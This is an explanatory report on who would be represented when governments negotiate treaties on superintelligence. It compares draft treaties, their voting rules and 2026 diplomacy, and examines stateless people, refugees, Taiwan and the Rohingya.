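# Who is represented when governments make treaties on superintelligence?

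## What would a treaty on superintelligence settle?

*Superintelligence* here means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A treaty on superintelligence would be a written agreement between governments, binding under international law, on whether and how anyone may build it. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted texts for one. In September 2026, a few governments told the United Nations that the world needs, or may need, a convention on AI more broadly.

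The word is also used more loosely in current diplomacy. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and used "super intelligence" instead (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). Four days later, the White House said that President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to the new name (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A US government statement on "super intelligence" may therefore concern AI of any capability.

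An AI's *alignment target* is what its makers build it to pursue or obey, including whose interests and wishes count. Engineers could make an AI follow its target perfectly and still do great harm if the target were, say, the will of one dictator. *Legitimacy* is the right to make binding decisions for others, as distinct from the power to do so. Governments with enough chips and soldiers could perhaps impose an AI agreement on the whole world, but the people living under it could still fairly ask who had authorised those governments to decide for them.

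### How governments make a treaty

Delegates begin by negotiating a text. Governments are willing to start because nothing binds them at this stage. Each can test what its rivals will accept, and trade one clause for another, before it gives anything up. Once the delegates agree on the wording, they adopt it, and no government can then change it alone.

Next, states sign the treaty. For most large treaties, a state that signs announces that it intends to join, and in the meantime it must do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Leaders can therefore sign before they have approval at home. A state formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty. In many countries the legislature must vote first, and it may refuse. The United States signed the treaty banning nuclear test explosions in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. Finally, the treaty enters into force, usually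 when a stated number of states have ratified it, since few governments would accept limits that their competitors didn't face. A state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty in force is a *party* to it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, contains the best-known draft treaty on superintelligence. The draft is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a UN committee of eighteen nations negotiated. The nuclear treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it. It now has 191 parties, most of which joined on terms that other states had negotiated.

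Private people act in this sequence only through their governments. The treaty still affects them, because each party has to bring its own law into line with it. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues would oblige every party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders, and a programmer in Lagos or Lyon would be subject to that ban under national law.

The parties also have sole control over ending a treaty or leaving it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes the rule from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies how treaties work. Under this rule, a treaty ends, or a party leaves, either as the treaty's text provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties.

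### Banning it, building it together, or choosing whom it serves

A treaty might forbid or slow the development of superintelligence, set up a joint project to build advanced AI, or specify the alignment target (the goals or values an AI is meant to follow). One treaty could do all three, but each requires very different things from negotiators.

Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Anyone who owned more than sixteen top-end chips of the H100 class, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The parties would also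 restrict research that advances toward superintelligence. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

The drafters believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. If they are right, representation matters least here, because a ban that prevents this protects a refugee as fully as a minister, whether or not the refugee had a say in the negotiations.

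Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, and those losses might not fall evenly across countries. Governments outside the leading AI powers have raised concerns about such losses. At the UN in September, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, warned that pacing AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

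A joint project also gives negotiators something to share out. Existing proposals aim to build competitive frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time, and stop short of superintelligence. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5, and recommends that mid-sized economies pool what they have. According to the South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, President Macron of France similarly invited states at the General Assembly to combine money and computing power in an open-source frontier model.

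Part of the case for pooling is about values. A memo described by Uppsala University (2026), which Paris Peace Forum's blueprint closely resembles, warns that states that simply adopt foreign systems give up control over how those systems are built and what values they embed. By the same reasoning, if France loses its say over values by depending on American or Chinese AI, Malawi would lose its say by depending on a European consortium's AI, and so would people inside the consortium whose governments ignore them.

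A treaty that fixed the alignment target would decide that question outright. In a simplified case, the AI would choose whatever maximizes the sum *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …, where each *u* measures how well things go for one person and each *w* is the weight that person receives. The negotiators would be writing the list of people and their weights, which they would not need to do to limit training. Someone with a weight of zero would fare well only by luck or because someone on the list cared about them. If the negotiators instead told the AI to obey a council of governments, each person's weight would depend on how much their government listened to them.

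Mistakes in choosing an AI's target would also be harder to undo than mistakes in a ban. Parties to a ban can raise the training limit later, and people whom the negotiators overlooked can lobby for an amendment. An AI much more capable than its makers, already pursuing the target they gave it, might leave them no practical way to change that target, so people left out of it may never get the chance to be included. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists this kind of "value lock-in" among the grand challenges of the period in which AI speeds up its own progress and everyone else's.

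Companies currently decide how their own models should behave. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), by a group of non-governmental figures, asks developers at least to publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour. Outsiders could then read those principles, but they still wouldn't choose them.

### Agreeing on a minimum and deferring the rest

Governments that disagree about religion, liberty and the proper reach of the state are unlikely to agree on what goals a superintelligence should have. Some proposals therefore rely on *deferral*, in which the parties agree now on a minimum, chiefly to do nothing irreversible, and promise a process to settle the hard value questions later. In this report, *treaty-mandated deliberation* means a process of this kind that the treaty itself requires.

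Diplomats have deferred decisions in treaties before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left its duration to be decided at a conference after twenty-five years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. The 1992 climate convention committed its parties to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without saying how much warming is dangerous. Governments did not agree to aim for less than 2 °C until 2010, at Cancún, and first wrote a temperature goal into a treaty in 2015, in Paris. Both cases show that deferring a decision can keep an agreement intact. The climate case also shows that waiting may do harm, since global emissions kept rising in the meantime.

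Finke applies the idea to a limit on AI training. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation, founded at the start, works out the conditions under which development could safely resume. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He found little to copy in the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, because none sets conditions for ending altogether once its purpose has been achieved.

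A ban with an end date of this kind raises a question of values. Finke notes that the parties would have to agree on why they had limited AI, and the possible reasons include human extinction, military instability and unemployment. A council that cares mostly about extinction might lift the limit once the technical problem of control looked solved, while one that cares about jobs might keep it. Finke expects governments to resent an expert body that weighs the risks differently from them, and to see it as a limit on their sovereignty. A public statement of October 2025, which Scher and colleagues cite in support of their ban, calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", so it matters a good deal which public is counted.

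MacAskill and Moorhouse think the parties could leave only some of these issues to a trustworthy superintelligence, because some problems will arrive before it does and others can be solved only early. Their main example of the second kind is an agreement to share power after advanced AI arrives, which is presumably easier to reach while nobody knows who will have the most power. They also doubt that there will be much time. In their scenario, AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, while people think and institutions meet at roughly the same speed as before. Deferring decisions requires years of deliberation, so the parties would probably have to limit development to secure that time.

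Deferring the choice of alignment target also moves the important decision out of the treaty text. Suppose the only clause on the target says that a council will choose it in 2045. On whom the AI serves, the treaty then contains only a list of the council's members and a rule for how they decide, and it guarantees nothing to a person with no voice on the council. What happens until the council agrees matters nearly as much. If a ban stands until then, members who prefer the ban can keep it by never agreeing. If a joint project is already running a powerful AI, delay favours whoever operates it. A government that scrutinised every article on chips and inspections, but accepted the article on the council's membership without scrutiny, would give up most of what it came to protect.

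### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Diplomats have so far produced only declarations and proposals to explore a treaty. On 21 September 2026, at the opening of the General Assembly's main week, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. It asks companies to submit to mandatory testing before they release a model, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The original signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including two from Finland. Many accounts, among them Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*, count 22 countries instead. Neither the American nor the Chinese president signed.

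The declaration's central demand is that AI remain under "human direction, oversight and control". Almost everyone can agree to this because it does not specify which humans would be in charge.

Two governments went further and raised the idea of a convention. Jahangir and Hendrix report that President Erdoğan of Türkiye called a common legal framework "long overdue" and urged faster movement toward a UN convention on AI. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, was more tentative. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him asking states to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Such a convention would set out principles and institutions first and leave the detailed obligations for later, as the climate convention did. Balakrishnan did not want a ban, and he thought it too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry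 between the superpowers and the money involved. But he wanted every state to have a meaningful stake in whatever rules emerged. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the same demand more strongly, saying that a technology that will affect every state needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to construct "a globalist scheme" to control AI. Earlier that day, Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). The Dialogue, which meets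 again in New York in May 2027, is a forum for discussion and does not bind anyone.

Newer agreements are no firmer. On 9 November six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026, published by the Prime Minister of Canada), which promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and four civil society signatories joined them. A year earlier, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, had asked for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. With a few weeks left before that deadline, governments have not agreed on any red lines that bind the leading developers.

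Washington and Beijing, meanwhile, deal with each other directly. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that after their September summit they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side has explained how that would work. None of these agreements is a treaty, but if binding limits on advanced AI do come, they may well come from these bilateral talks and not from the General Assembly, and two governments would then write the first text.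 Scher and colleagues planned for roughly that in their draft, where the executive council starts with two members, the United States and China.

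## Who votes under the draft treaties?

Scher and colleagues propose a council with two members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text from the same institute that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council on which every government that joins has a vote. The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, wrote one design in which countries vote according to what they invest, and another in which they send delegates to a convention where the United States would probably decide the outcome. Under the design from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, governments would settle disputes by bargaining. None of these designs gives a vote to anyone except a government.

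### One government, one vote

The parties to the book's draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. Each party would have one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year, sets overall policy and adopts the budget. The conference would also elect ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council for two-year terms, with those ten seats spread across the world's regions. The other five seats would belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The Executive Council would approve inspections and appoint a director-general to run the third organ, a technical secretariat.

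The five permanent members can each veto a resolution at the UN, but on this council they would have only one vote each. Most decisions would need a majority, which is eight votes if all fifteen members attend, so the ten elected members could outvote the five. They could even appoint a director-general whom all five opposed, since that takes a two-thirds vote, or ten of fifteen. Low attendance would help the permanent members. Ten members make a quorum, and a vote on changing the training limits counts only those present and voting, so if the five attended with only five others, they would need one ally to win.

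The director-general could also change the training limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Only parties to the treaty can raise a dispute, so a programmer in Lagos who thought the new limits unreasonable could only ask the Nigerian government to object, and Nigeria might not be on the council that year.

Under the draft, the agency may interview AI researchers and track where they are, and governments must protect whistleblowers from retaliation. A whistleblower could report a hidden data centre but would have no vote on the agency's response.

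Adding a representative of refugees, for example, would be hard once the treaty was in force. A change to the voting procedure counts as an amendment, which is considered only if a third of the parties agree and fails if any party rejects it. If the treaty had 191 parties, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, the amendment would pass only about 15 percent of the time (0.99¹⁹¹ ≈ 0.15). Governments influence one another, so the real odds could be better, but one government that feared its own minorities would be enough to block the amendment.

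Later in 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty without a conference. The United States and China would set policy by consensus, and each could veto any decision of the technical body. The two countries would also choose which other parties, if any, could join a debate. Inspectors from both would have to approve every training run above 10²² operations, in writing and on site. A Brazilian university training a mid-sized model would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese official, and Brazil would have no vote on the rules.

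The drafters start with a council of two because fewer members can change the rules faster and the treaty can't work unless both powers take part. They expect the council to grow, and they leave its membership to negotiation, in which each state would use whatever advantages it has. Until the council grew, two governments that rule a little over a fifth of humanity would decide for everyone.

### Votes in proportion to investment

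MacAskill's main design, proposed in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is a joint project in which a group of governments would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. He calls the organisation "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners began under interim agreements in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* covers the consortium's history.

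Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence with one another, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list to make Chinese participation more likely. China and Taiwan could join later by buying shares in the project.

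Under MacAskill's draft, countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go free to countries "in good standing", chiefly those that agree not to train frontier models of their own. Half of that 10 percent would be split equally between these countries and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, though companies and individuals would not get votes. A country would get a seat on the board of governors if it had supplied more than 1 percent of the investment, so a country that held only free shares would presumably have no seat.

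Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 percent of the vote, would win even if every other member opposed it. Japan could own several percent of the project and collect its share of the profits, but its vote could never change the result of these decisions.

Members would need two-thirds of the vote to make major decisions, including deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers others would need to run it), excluding a would-be member, judging which countries are in good standing, and amending the treaty. They would need the same majority to set constraints on the AI's constitution, the document that describes how the AI should behave, and this is how they would choose the project's alignment target. MacAskill wants constraints that stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, but the members would have to vote for them.

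### Who could reach two-thirds?

If all 100 points of equity carried votes, a two-thirds majority would require 66.67. The United States has 52, so it would need 14.67 from others. The other eight founders hold 15, which gives the nine founders 67 together, just enough to pass a decision. The other countries, where about nine in ten people live, could buy all the shares on sale and keep the whole reserve and still have only 33 points, too few to block a decision the founders agree on.

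Shares bought by companies carry no votes. If only voting shares count toward the total and companies buy *c* points, the American share of the vote is 52/(100 − *c*). The United States would therefore reach two-thirds, enough to take major decisions alone, if companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale. It could also take major decisions alone on the first day, before anyone had bought any points, because only 77 points would then carry votes.

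It is also unclear whether the reserved shares carry votes. MacAskill bases voting on equity in general, but his appendix lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits that members would receive and countries merely in good standing would not. If the reserved shares carry no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 points to give the United States two-thirds of the votes.

| Situation, if only voting shares count | Voting points | US share | All nine founders' share |
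|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23 points | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Companies buy 22 points, countries buy 1 | 78 | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| Nobody has bought any of the 23 points | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Reserved shares do not vote; companies buy 12 points, countries buy 11 | 78 | 66.7% | 85.9% |

MacAskill writes of two-thirds of "vote share", which most naturally means a share of the votes that exist. If a treaty instead fixed the total at 100, company purchases would have the opposite effect. If companies held all 23 points and the reserve did not vote, only 67 votes would remain, and a major decision would need 66.67 of them. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block a change to the AI's constitution. The counting rule might determine whether Washington chose the alignment target alone or needed the consent of eight other governments, but negotiators could easily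 treat it as a technical detail.

The main text of the proposal also requires at least two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. That means six of the nine, so the United States would need five partners however many votes it had. The plain-English treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote. The omission may be a slip, since he publishes the design as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. But the treaty, not the essay, would bind governments. Under the treaty as drafted, if only voting shares counted, the United States could at times settle the AI's constitution by itself, and could amend the treaty too.

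Some of his safeguards don't depend on votes. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. These measures would probably protect the Netherlands better than its votes would. They wouldn't protect Kenya, which would have no kill switch or share of the weights.

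MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he isn't happy about it, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control over AGI. He concedes that a UN-led project would be more legitimate, but says it would be less feasible, more likely to make concessions to authoritarian countries, and easier to stall in the Security Council.

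He also intends the treaty to be temporary, with definitive arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. He gives no separate rule for adopting them, so the countries with votes under the first treaty would presumably decide who votes under the second.

### Deciding without a voting rule

MacAskill's other proposal has no voting rule. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for a month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion, or runaway AI progress, was starting. During that month, it would host a convention to draft treaties on the problems ahead. Other countries could send delegates if they had verifiably paused too and had not done anything aggressive, such as stealing model weights. The delegates would offer input, but MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, because he thinks a plan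 that gave others more power would be much less feasible. He compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he says the United States wrote almost entirely.

MacAskill lists nine topics for the convention, including new weapons of mass destruction, the ownership of resources in space, the protection of democracy once armies no longer need soldiers, and the rights of digital minds. That leaves a little over three days for each, and hardly any time for delegates to consult people at home. He would let the convention run longer if necessary, and he expects AI to help with the deliberation by then. Outside government, AI researchers might have the most leverage. MacAskill suggests they could form a union and stop work unless the United States kept its promise, an option not open to most of the people the treaties would govern.

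AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario that its writers offer as a recommendation, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. When it came out in July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it was also meant to spread power across more companies and countries. Under the deal, called Plan A, the data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods. If the deal broke down, each power could destroy the computing capacity its rival had built since the deal began, for instance with kill switches, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Other governments follow these two. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the pause begins when the United States and China agree, "and by extension the rest of the world".

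In the scenario, a dispute begins in 2031 when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because they can no longer test a model once and rely on the result. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. From then on, countries ban whatever training practices "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" generally consider unsafe.

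*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique that quotes this episode at length, objects that the episode includes no procedure for making decisions. Agreements normally limit the outcomes that threats can produce, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. In the episode, the two leaders have better information than before, but the stronger one still prevails. The critic suspects that the procedure is missing because any that Washington would accept would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want a third country to cast the deciding vote.

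It is also hard to say who would have a majority of clout, so a small country could not work out its weight before signing. If clout were based on computing capacity, the United States alone would have a majority, because the Paris Peace Forum puts its share of that capacity at about 75 percent. If clout were based on the ability to destroy a rival's chips, the two powers would be roughly equal and nearly every other country would have none.

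One of the scenario's writers replied to the critique that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. In his view, even a "relatively structureless" deal is better than none. That is a fair answer to someone who fears an uncontrolled race, but it is less reassuring to people outside the two governments. In the same discussion, a commenter argued that governments carrying out any plan to spread power could follow the same plan but keep the power for themselves, and that they would rationally do so. The writer answered that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than one dictator. But a democracy can restrain the others only if it has some say in the decisions, and the critic doubts that any democracy besides the United States would have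 a say, since China would object to being outvoted.

According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026), the AI Futures Project's supplement on governing space warns that people who expect bargaining power to determine how the future is divided will spend the critical years competing for position instead of reducing the danger. The scenario's epilogue gives everyone a sellable claim on resources in space. A commenter on the scenario's announcement estimated each claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe.

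Taken literally, "everyone" includes stateless people, so a refugee would start with the same claim as a president. That is more than the other designs offer her, but she would own property without having a vote. Governments would decide whether to hand out the claims at all. One option in the supplement, quoted in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, is to send a superintelligent "nightwatchman" with every space probe to stop people from seizing what belongs to others. The safety of the refugee's property would then depend on the nightwatchman's instructions, which she would have had no part in writing.

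### How much would one person count?

The table compares how much voting weight each design gives a person in Tuvalu, a Pacific state with about 10,000 people, in India, with about 1.46 billion, and in the United States, with about 345 million. A weight of 1 is what a person would have if everyone on Earth counted equally. The calculations use a world of 8.2 billion people and 193 states. The equity rows assume that neither Tuvalu nor India buys any shares, and measure votes out of 100 points.

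| Voting rule | One Tuvaluan | One Indian | One American | One stateless person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 4,200 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0 |
| MacAskill's equity, if reserved shares vote | 210 | 0.05 | 12 | 0 |
| MacAskill's equity, if they do not | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Votes by population | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When each state has one vote, a Tuvaluan has about 146,000 times the weight of an Indian. Allocating votes by equity helps Americans most in practice. An American would have about 240 times the weight of an Indian, and still about nine times if India bought all 23 points on sale. The Tuvaluan's figure of 210 in the second row matters little, because the United States would win every ordinary vote.

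Allocating votes by population would remove these differences between nationals of different countries. It would also give India and China together about 35 percent of the vote, enough to block any decision that needed two-thirds. That is one reason to doubt that the United States would agree.

The stateless person has no vote under any of the rules, because each rule gives votes to governments and no government considers her its national. Counting residents instead of nationals wouldn't help her, because she would add slightly to the weight of the government she lived under, which might be the one that had refused her citizenship.

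Allocating votes by population also gives rulers more power the more people they rule. An autocrat with 100 million subjects would cast 1.2 percent of the world's votes even if all of them disagreed with him. MacAskill's plan does this on a small scale, since it divides 5 percent of the equity by population. A country stays in good standing if it doesn't train large models without permission or attack the members, however it treats its own people. A dictator who met those conditions would receive shares, and perhaps votes, based on a population that includes the people he has imprisoned. Elected governments also cast votes on behalf of citizens who voted against them, but those citizens can try to replace the government at the next election.

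## Who has no government speaking for them?

A stateless woman in Bangladesh, a voter in Taiwan and a political prisoner in Belarus would probably all go unheard in a negotiation between governments. Giving Taiwan a seat would help only the voter, because the stateless woman has no government that could fill a seat and the prisoner's government already has one.

| Who goes unheard | Why no government speaks for them | What would help |
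|---|---|---|
| Stateless people | No state considers them its nationals | A nationality, or a representative who needs no state |
| Refugees from persecution | The government that claims them is the one they fled | A host government or other body that takes up their interests |
| People whose authorities lack a seat | Other governments reject those authorities or dispute who they are | Admission of the authorities they accept |
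| People under unrepresentative governments | Their government has a seat but does not answer to them | A way to be heard that bypasses the government |
| People whose state is outside the treaty | Their government was not invited, or refused to join | An invitation, or duties that the parties accept toward outsiders |
| Future people | They do not exist yet | Someone alive who acts for them |

### People whom no state claims

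A *stateless person* is someone whom no state considers its national under its law. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, estimates in *Global Trends* (2026) that there were 4.5 million stateless people at the end of 2025, or about one person in 1,800. The estimate includes people of undetermined nationality, some of whom may turn out to be citizens somewhere. But it leaves out many more, because only 100 countries supplied data, and some of the others have known stateless populations. A government that refuses to give people papers has little reason to count them. The recorded number rose in Bangladesh last year mainly because officials registered the fingerprints and other biometric data of people who had arrived earlier.

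About 46,100 people gained a nationality or had one confirmed in 2025. At that rate, reaching everyone already recorded as stateless would take nearly a century, even if nobody else became stateless.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt fled Nazi Germany in 1933 and was stateless for years before she became an American citizen. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she argued that lacking a state is worse than losing a vote. Eighteenth-century declarations had proclaimed rights for every human being, but when European governments stripped people of citizenship between the world wars, no court or police force had the job of upholding those people's rights. They had lost what Arendt called the "right to have rights", the right to belong to a political community that must take one's claims seriously. They lacked "a place in the world which makes opinions significant and actions effective".

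A Norwegian who fails to change her government's position on an AI treaty can still campaign, go to court and vote against the government at the next election, and ministers know this while they negotiate. No minister in any country has to worry about losing a stateless person's vote. Arendt also proposed testing whether the law had cast someone out by asking if he would be better off committing a small burglary. Police could detain or expel a stateless man at will, but once they charged him with theft, he got a lawyer, a hearing and a judge who had to follow rules.

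The law has improved since Arendt wrote. Under the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights, governments owe most rights to everyone in their territory, and conventions of 1954 and 1961 address statelessness. But the covenant guarantees the vote only to citizens, and neither Bangladesh nor Myanmar has joined either convention. A stateless person may now have a right to a fair trial but still has no say in what governments agree to.

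### The Rohingya at the negotiating table

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, where a 1982 citizenship law left most of them without a nationality. UNHCR counts 1.8 million of them, 41 percent of all recorded stateless people. In August 2017, after an attack by Rohingya insurgents, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh.

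Three months later, Myanmar and Bangladesh signed an agreement to send the Rohingya refugees back. No Rohingya delegate took part, and the agreement's title referred to them as "displaced persons from Rakhine State". Bangladesh wanted to empty its camps, Myanmar wanted to control who returned, and the refugees wanted citizenship and safety. The agreement did not promise citizenship. It also required the refugees to prove that they had lived in Myanmar, though many had fled burning villages without papers. Bangladesh also wanted Myanmar to accept them as its own people, but it had no reason to hold out for terms that would delay their departure.

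Officials sent buses to the camps in November 2018 and August 2019 to carry out the repatriation agreement, but nobody got on. The Rohingya could block the agreement because it depended on their cooperation. Governments that chose a superintelligence's alignment target would not need the cooperation of the people they left out.

The Rohingya have done better in court, but only because another state sued on their behalf. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, and Gambia brought a case there against Myanmar in 2019 under the Genocide Convention. On 19 November 2026 the court decided by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It was the court's first such ruling against any state, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The judges ordered Myanmar to let the Rohingya return safely and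 to pay compensation.

AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reported that Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair. If the government refuses to comply, the court can only tell the Security Council. Gambia also had a treaty to rely on, because Myanmar had joined the Genocide Convention decades earlier. No treaty yet specifies whom a superintelligence must serve, so a government that wanted to help the Rohingya in the same way would have no treaty to sue under.

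### Refugees who still have a nationality

Most refugees are citizens of the country they left. UNHCR's total of 41.6 million refugees consists of about 27 million under its own mandate, 8.7 million people in similar circumstances who need protection, and 6 million Palestinians under the mandate of a separate UN agency, UNRWA. Changes in counting method can alter these numbers considerably. UNRWA's figure for Lebanon fell from 486,300 to 228,300 in a year because the agency began to distinguish Palestinians who live there from those who are only registered there.

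The total includes many people whose government would still speak for them. About 5.2 million are Ukrainians, most of whom fled a foreign invasion rather than their own state. But the total leaves out 9 million asylum-seekers waiting for a decision and 68.7 million people who have fled their homes without crossing a border, some of them to escape their own country's army.

A host government could represent refugees' interests, but it seldom gives them a way to make it do so. Among refugees under UNHCR's mandate and others the agency protects abroad, 70 percent belong to groups that have been in exile for at least five years. Governments reported giving citizenship or permanent residence to only 93,500 refugees in 2025, and permanent residents usually can't vote in national elections.

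### Authorities without a seat

Taiwan's 23 million people freely elect their president and parliament, but the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and Taiwan has had none since. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so limits on chips would affect Taiwan more than almost anywhere else, yet it is not among MacAskill's nine founders. Beijing might claim to sign for Taiwan, but it couldn't send inspectors into the factories there. Governments have found a way to include Taiwan before, when the World Trade Organization admitted it in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

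The people of Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony, are in a weaker position. Morocco controls most of the territory. In 1976 the independence movement, the Polisario Front, declared a republic, which belongs to the African Union but not to the UN. If Morocco signed a treaty and applied it there, the treaty would bind Sahrawis who reject Moroccan rule.

In other cases everyone agrees that the state exists, but two governments claim to represent it. *Recognition Rules* (Cole, Hachem and Hathaway, 2025) lists recent disputes of this kind in Venezuela, Libya, Yemen, Myanmar, Afghanistan and Niger, which together have about 200 million people.

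At the UN, such disputes go to the General Assembly's Credentials Committee, whose nine members have always included the United States, China and Russia (or the Soviet Union before it). *Representation of Member States at the United Nations* (Amirfar, Zamour and Pickard, 2022) describes a committee that meets in private, publishes no record of its meetings and almost never explains its decisions. In 1950 UN lawyers proposed judging a new government by whether it had effective authority over its territory and whether most of the population habitually obeyed it. The Assembly resolved instead to judge each case by its circumstances and the principles of the UN Charter. When the committee postpones a decision, the delegate who already has the seat keeps it.

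The committee postponed its decision on Myanmar again on 2 December 2026. Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun therefore keeps the country's UN seat, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026), although the regime in the capital, Naypyidaw, wants to replace him with a former colonel. He represents the National Unity Government, which opponents of the February 2021 coup formed and which traces its authority to the 2020 election. In Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), 191 organisations welcomed the decision but conceded that the seat does not protect civilians from airstrikes.

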